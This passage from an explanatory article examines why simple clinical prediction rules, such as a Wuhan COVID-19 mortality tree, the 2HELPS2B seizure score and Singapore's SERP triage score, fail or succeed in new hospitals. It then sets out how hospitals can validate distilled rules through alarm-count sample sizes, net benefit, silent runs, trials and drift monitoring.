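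Results elsewhere varied. *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.69 in Chicago. Ferreira also cites a paper on a test in New York, with "limited clinical utility" in its title. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reported that, for 120 patients in India, the tree correctly predicted whether patients would die in 88% of cases but the severity of their illness in only 65%. The 88% is hard to interpret without the number of deaths, since predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 80% of the Dutch patients.

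### Why the tree failed elsewhere

The tree's cut-offs separated survivors from patients who died in Wuhan, but survivors in Europe had much worse blood results. The table gives survivors' median results in Chatterjee and colleagues' data.

| Blood test | Result that counts against the patient | Wuhan survivors | Dutch survivors | French survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDH | Above 365 | 251 | 314 | 389 |
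| CRP | Above 41.2 | 19 | 66 | 136 |
| Lymphocytes | 14.7% or less | 24% | 15% | 9% |

The typical French survivor had values on the side of all three cut-offs that predicted death. These patients were already in intensive care, and the tree had learned to separate very sick patients from mildly ill ones, so it could not distinguish those who survived from those who died.

Chicago had a similar problem. The average LDH there was 386, compared with 274 in Wuhan, and more than a quarter of the patients with a result were above 365. The tree therefore predicted death at its first question for at least 37 patients, but only 21 people in the whole test group died, so at least two in five of those predictions were wrong. Galanter and colleagues doubt that racial differences explain the higher LDH and suggest that patients may have come to hospital at a different point in their illness.

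LDH was still a useful measurement. Another model from Wuhan, a weighted sum of age, LDH and CRP, had an AUROC of 0.89 in Chicago. If every patient's LDH is a third higher, a weighted sum can still rank them roughly correctly, but a fixed cut-off puts many of them in the wrong group. The weighted sum would have the same weakness if a hospital used it as a yes-or-no alarm with a cut-off from Wuhan. A hospital that adopts someone else's tree should therefore first compare its own patients' values with each threshold. This check needs no outcome data and could have given an early warning here.

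The timing of the blood tests probably also made the original results look better. Yan and colleagues tested the tree on each patient's latest complete set of results, often from close to death or discharge, but doctors need the prediction at admission, when it is harder to make. In Ferreira's reanalysis of the Wuhan data, no patient whose LDH was below the median in the last sample died, compared with 9.4% of those below the median in the first sample after admission.

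Many patients could not have received a prediction. Only 44.5% of the London patients had an LDH result from around the time of admission, and the Chicago researchers could apply the tree to only 70% of their patients. Gupta and colleagues estimated the missing values statistically, which a doctor at the bedside can't easily do.

### A seizure score and an emergency score

2HELPS2B is a points score that estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures, including seizures with no visible convulsions. It has six items, one about earlier seizures and five about patterns in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Its developers fitted it to recorded seizures rather than to a larger model's judgments.

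*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025) reports that several studies have validated the score's predictions in patients with critical illness or acute brain injury. These studies measure accuracy by comparing the predictions with actual seizures on the recordings. They don't show whether patients recover better when doctors use the score to decide how long to monitor them.

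The 2025 study applies the score to routine EEGs because many hospitals can't provide the continuous monitoring the score was designed for. The points stay the same, but a short recording may miss an occasional pattern, and the patient would then score too low. The score therefore needs a new validation when staff change how they collect an input, even if the rules haven't changed.

Other researchers have begun to compare the score with broader outcomes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (October 2026) examines whether past patients in several hospitals who had higher scores were slower to regain consciousness or more likely to die. A link would make the score more informative, but only comparing patients treated with and without it could show whether using it helps.

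Singapore's Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP) estimates an emergency patient's risk of death. Its developers used AutoScore, which ranks possible inputs with a random forest and then fits a points score to real outcomes rather than to the forest's predictions. As with the Wuhan tree, a complex model guided only the choice of inputs.

The developers built three versions of their triage tool, for deaths within 2, 7 and 30 days. According to *Development and Assessment of an Interpretable Machine Learning Triage Tool*, all three were more accurate than several existing scores at identifying patients who died. The 30-day version also performed well on deaths within two or three days. Only 0.8% of patients died within two days, so the developers had few deaths to fit the two-day version to. Developers who want rules for a rare emergency could similarly try fitting them to a more common,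 related outcome, but they would still need to test the rules on the emergency itself.

The scores that SERP beat include the Patient Acuity Category Scale, which Singapore's emergency departments use for triage. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* describes its four levels, which range from life-threatening cases to those that belong in primary care. Staff assign a level from the patient's complaint and vital signs while watching for warning signs such as confusion or severe pain.

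That comparison favours SERP because the triage scale measures urgency, not the risk of death. Someone with a dislocated shoulder needs prompt treatment but is very unlikely to die. A person with advanced cancer may have a high risk of dying within 30 days and still be able to wait an hour. SERP's better predictions are good evidence that it can identify patients at risk of death, but weaker evidence that it should be used to decide who is seen first.

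Yu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An external validation study of the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP)*, tested the score in South Korea. This was a harder test than using new patients in Singapore because the hospitals, patients and record-keeping all differ. The study again tested only prediction, so it could not show whether SERP would change what triage nurses do or benefit patients.

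### Nurses who could override the rules

Staff at Alfred Health went beyond prediction from old records and used COVID-19 rules to monitor patients for between 7 and 18 days. Clinicians had written these rules, so they were not surrogates either. Nurses reviewed the patients' reports and confirmed or overrode the risk level the rules assigned.

Sivasothy and colleagues call what happened in these two hospitals validation. This use shows that staff could run the rules in practice, but it isn't evidence that the levels were right, because the paper doesn't report how often nurses overrode the rules or what happened to the patients.

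A hospital that recorded every override could learn much more. Suppose nurses review 3,000 reports, of which the rules rate 100 as red. The nurses lower 30 of those and raise 15 others to red. The nurses then consider 85 reports to be red, and the rules had rated 70 of those red, or 82%.

That figure is probably too high, because the nurses see the rules' answer before giving their own. A nurse with many reports to read may accept a "green" without much thought. To check, the hospital could ask nurses to grade 300 of the other 2,900 reports without seeing the level the rules assigned. If they rate three as red, the 2,900 probably contain about 29 red reports, not 15, and the rules found only about 71% of all red reports. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three red reports.

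The rules also affected how much information the nurses received. Patients normally reported three times a day, but those the rules classified as at risk reported five times. If the rules wrongly classified someone as low risk, the nurses had fewer chances to notice the mistake.

The 109 patients sent an average of about 30 reports each, so the reports contain less information than the same number from different patients would. If the rules are wrong about one patient's condition, they may be wrong on most of that patient's reports. A hospital should therefore count the patients who had a missed alarm as well as the reports.

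### Why 50 alarms are too few

A hospital that distils its own rules should first measure their fidelity on high-risk cases by counting how many of the teacher model's alarms they reproduce. Suppose it wants to show that the rules reproduce at least 95% of these alarms, and the teacher model raised 50 alarms on its 1,000 test records.

If the rules keep 48 of the 50 alarms, the observed rate is 96%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99%, so the rules could be losing about 13% of the alarms.

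Even keeping all 50 alarms would not be enough to show that the rules keep more than 95% of alarms in general. Rules that keep exactly 95% have a 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, probability of keeping all 50 by luck, and researchers usually want that probability to be below 5%. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, the hospital needs at least 59 alarms if the rules miss none, and more if they miss any.

| Alarms missed | Fewest alarms needed to show that the rules keep at least 95% |
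|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

Good rules can still fail a test of this size. With 124 alarms and at most two misses allowed, rules with a true rate of 99% of alarms kept would pass 87% of the time, but rules with a true rate of 97% would pass only 28% of the time. To give the 97% rules a four-in-five chance of passing, the hospital would need about 630 alarms, or 12,600 records if the teacher flags 5% of patients. That is more than the 9,000 records needed to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, because it takes more data to show that rules exceed a minimum when they exceed it only slightly.

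To collect enough alarms from smaller groups of patients, the hospital can run the teacher on more of those patients' old records and save only the ones it flags, because the others don't affect the share of its alarms that the rules keep. The hospital still needs a sample of unflagged records to measure how many extra alarms the rules raise.

### Checking against outcomes and simpler methods

Once the rules match the teacher model closely enough, the hospital should compare the rules' answers with patients' outcomes and with the simplest alternatives. None of the 22 models tested in London was consistently more useful than the best single measurement, which was age for predicting death and oxygen level for predicting deterioration.

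Gupta and colleagues measured usefulness by net benefit, which counts the patients a rule correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If a hospital would accept four false alarms to find one patient who would otherwise die, each false alarm costs a quarter of a point. (They divide the total by the number of patients, which doesn't affect comparisons within a hospital.) For the Wuhan tree in Europe, the results are:

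| | Following the tree | Treating everyone as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 53 − 147/4 = 16.25 | 61 − 244/4 = 0 |
| France | 39 − 61/4 = 23.75 | 42 − 74/4 = 23.5 |

In the Netherlands, using the tree with this penalty was better than treating every patient as high risk, but in French intensive care it made almost no difference. A hospital with very few free beds would set a higher penalty, so clinicians should agree on it before they see the results.

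External validation then repeats the comparison on patients from a place or period not used to build the rules. For a surrogate, the hospital should run the teacher on these patients too. If both become less accurate, the teacher may have been wrong for this population. If only the surrogate does, its few questions probably leave out something that matters for these patients.

### A silent run beside the teacher

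In a silent run, software applies the rules to each new patient but hides the answers from staff. The teacher model reads the same cases, also without affecting care. The hospital can then compare the two under real conditions before mistakes can harm anyone.

Old records can't fully replace this step, because they don't always show what staff knew at the time. The London study used the measurement closest to arrival, which could be up to 24 hours away. A quarter of the patients who deteriorated did so within about seven hours of admission, so some of their results could have come too late to serve as a warning. During a silent run, the software can record when each input became available and whether the rules could have produced an answer in time.

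The run has to last long enough to collect the necessary alarms. If an emergency department sees 100 patients a day and the teacher flags 5%, collecting 124 alarms will take about 25 days. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, with the same alarm rate, it will take about eight months. The hospital could start using the rules for other patients sooner, or several hospitals could run the test at once.

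Clinicians should review cases on which the rules and the teacher disagree as they occur, because they can still examine or question those patients, which is impossible with old records. If a reviewer thinks a patient is in danger, the hospital must be able to alert the treating clinicians, even in a silent trial, so it should choose in advance who decides when to do this.

### A trial in use

Good predictions may not help patients, because nurses might ignore the alarms or get so many that they take longer to reach everyone. To find out whether the rules help, a hospital group could introduce them in one department at a time, in random order, and compare patients before and after each switch. The random order helps separate the effect of the rules from changes that affect every department, such as a bad flu season.

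Deaths are often too rare to be a trial's main measure. Suppose 0.8% of patients die within two days, as in Singapore, and the rules prevent one in ten of those deaths. A trial would need about 185,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole departments instead of individual patients. A smaller trial could measure how long seriously ill patients wait for treatment, along with unnecessary admissions and scans. It should also report deaths, even if there are too few to show whether the rules prevent them.

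Hospitals should compare such rules with their existing triage, which also makes mistakes. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* uses SERP to examine how much risk is reasonable when current practice is already risky. Rules that miss 8% of emergencies would be an improvement in a department where staff miss 12%, provided the rules don't miss many that staff would have caught.

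### Watching for drift

Rules can become less accurate after a hospital adopts them, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Development and evaluation of regression tree models for predicting in-hospital mortality*, a national registry study of simple COVID-19 trees, checks whether the trees' predicted risks, accuracy and selected variables stay stable across six surges of the pandemic.

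Researchers at the Chicago hospital built their own model on patients admitted before 9 May 2020 and tested it on those admitted over about the next three months. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.84. Part of the fall was expected because the first figure came from the patients used to build the model, but the risk of death had also changed with the date of admission.

The share of patients without an LDH result rose from 16.5% to 27.5% over the same period, perhaps because doctors had become more confident in their own judgment. A rule that needed LDH would have covered fewer patients, even if it had stayed as accurate for the rest. A hospital can detect this kind of change within days, before outcomes are available, by tracking how often each input is missing and what share of patients the rules flag.

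Outcomes also become harder to interpret once staff act on the alarms. If a flagged patient gets prompt treatment and survives, the alarm looks false in the records. A rule that works can therefore seem to get worse, and refitting it to the new outcomes could repeat the mistake about asthma in the pneumonia project. The hospital should record what treatment followed each alarm and have clinicians review a sample of the alarms.

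A hospital that has stopped using the teacher model can no longer measure the rules' fidelity to it on new patients. To continue measuring fidelity, the hospital could keep access to the same version and run it on a few hundred recent records every few months. If the supplier withdraws that version, staff can still use a newer model to find cases worth reviewing, but differences between its output and the rules may come from the change of model rather than a change in the patients.
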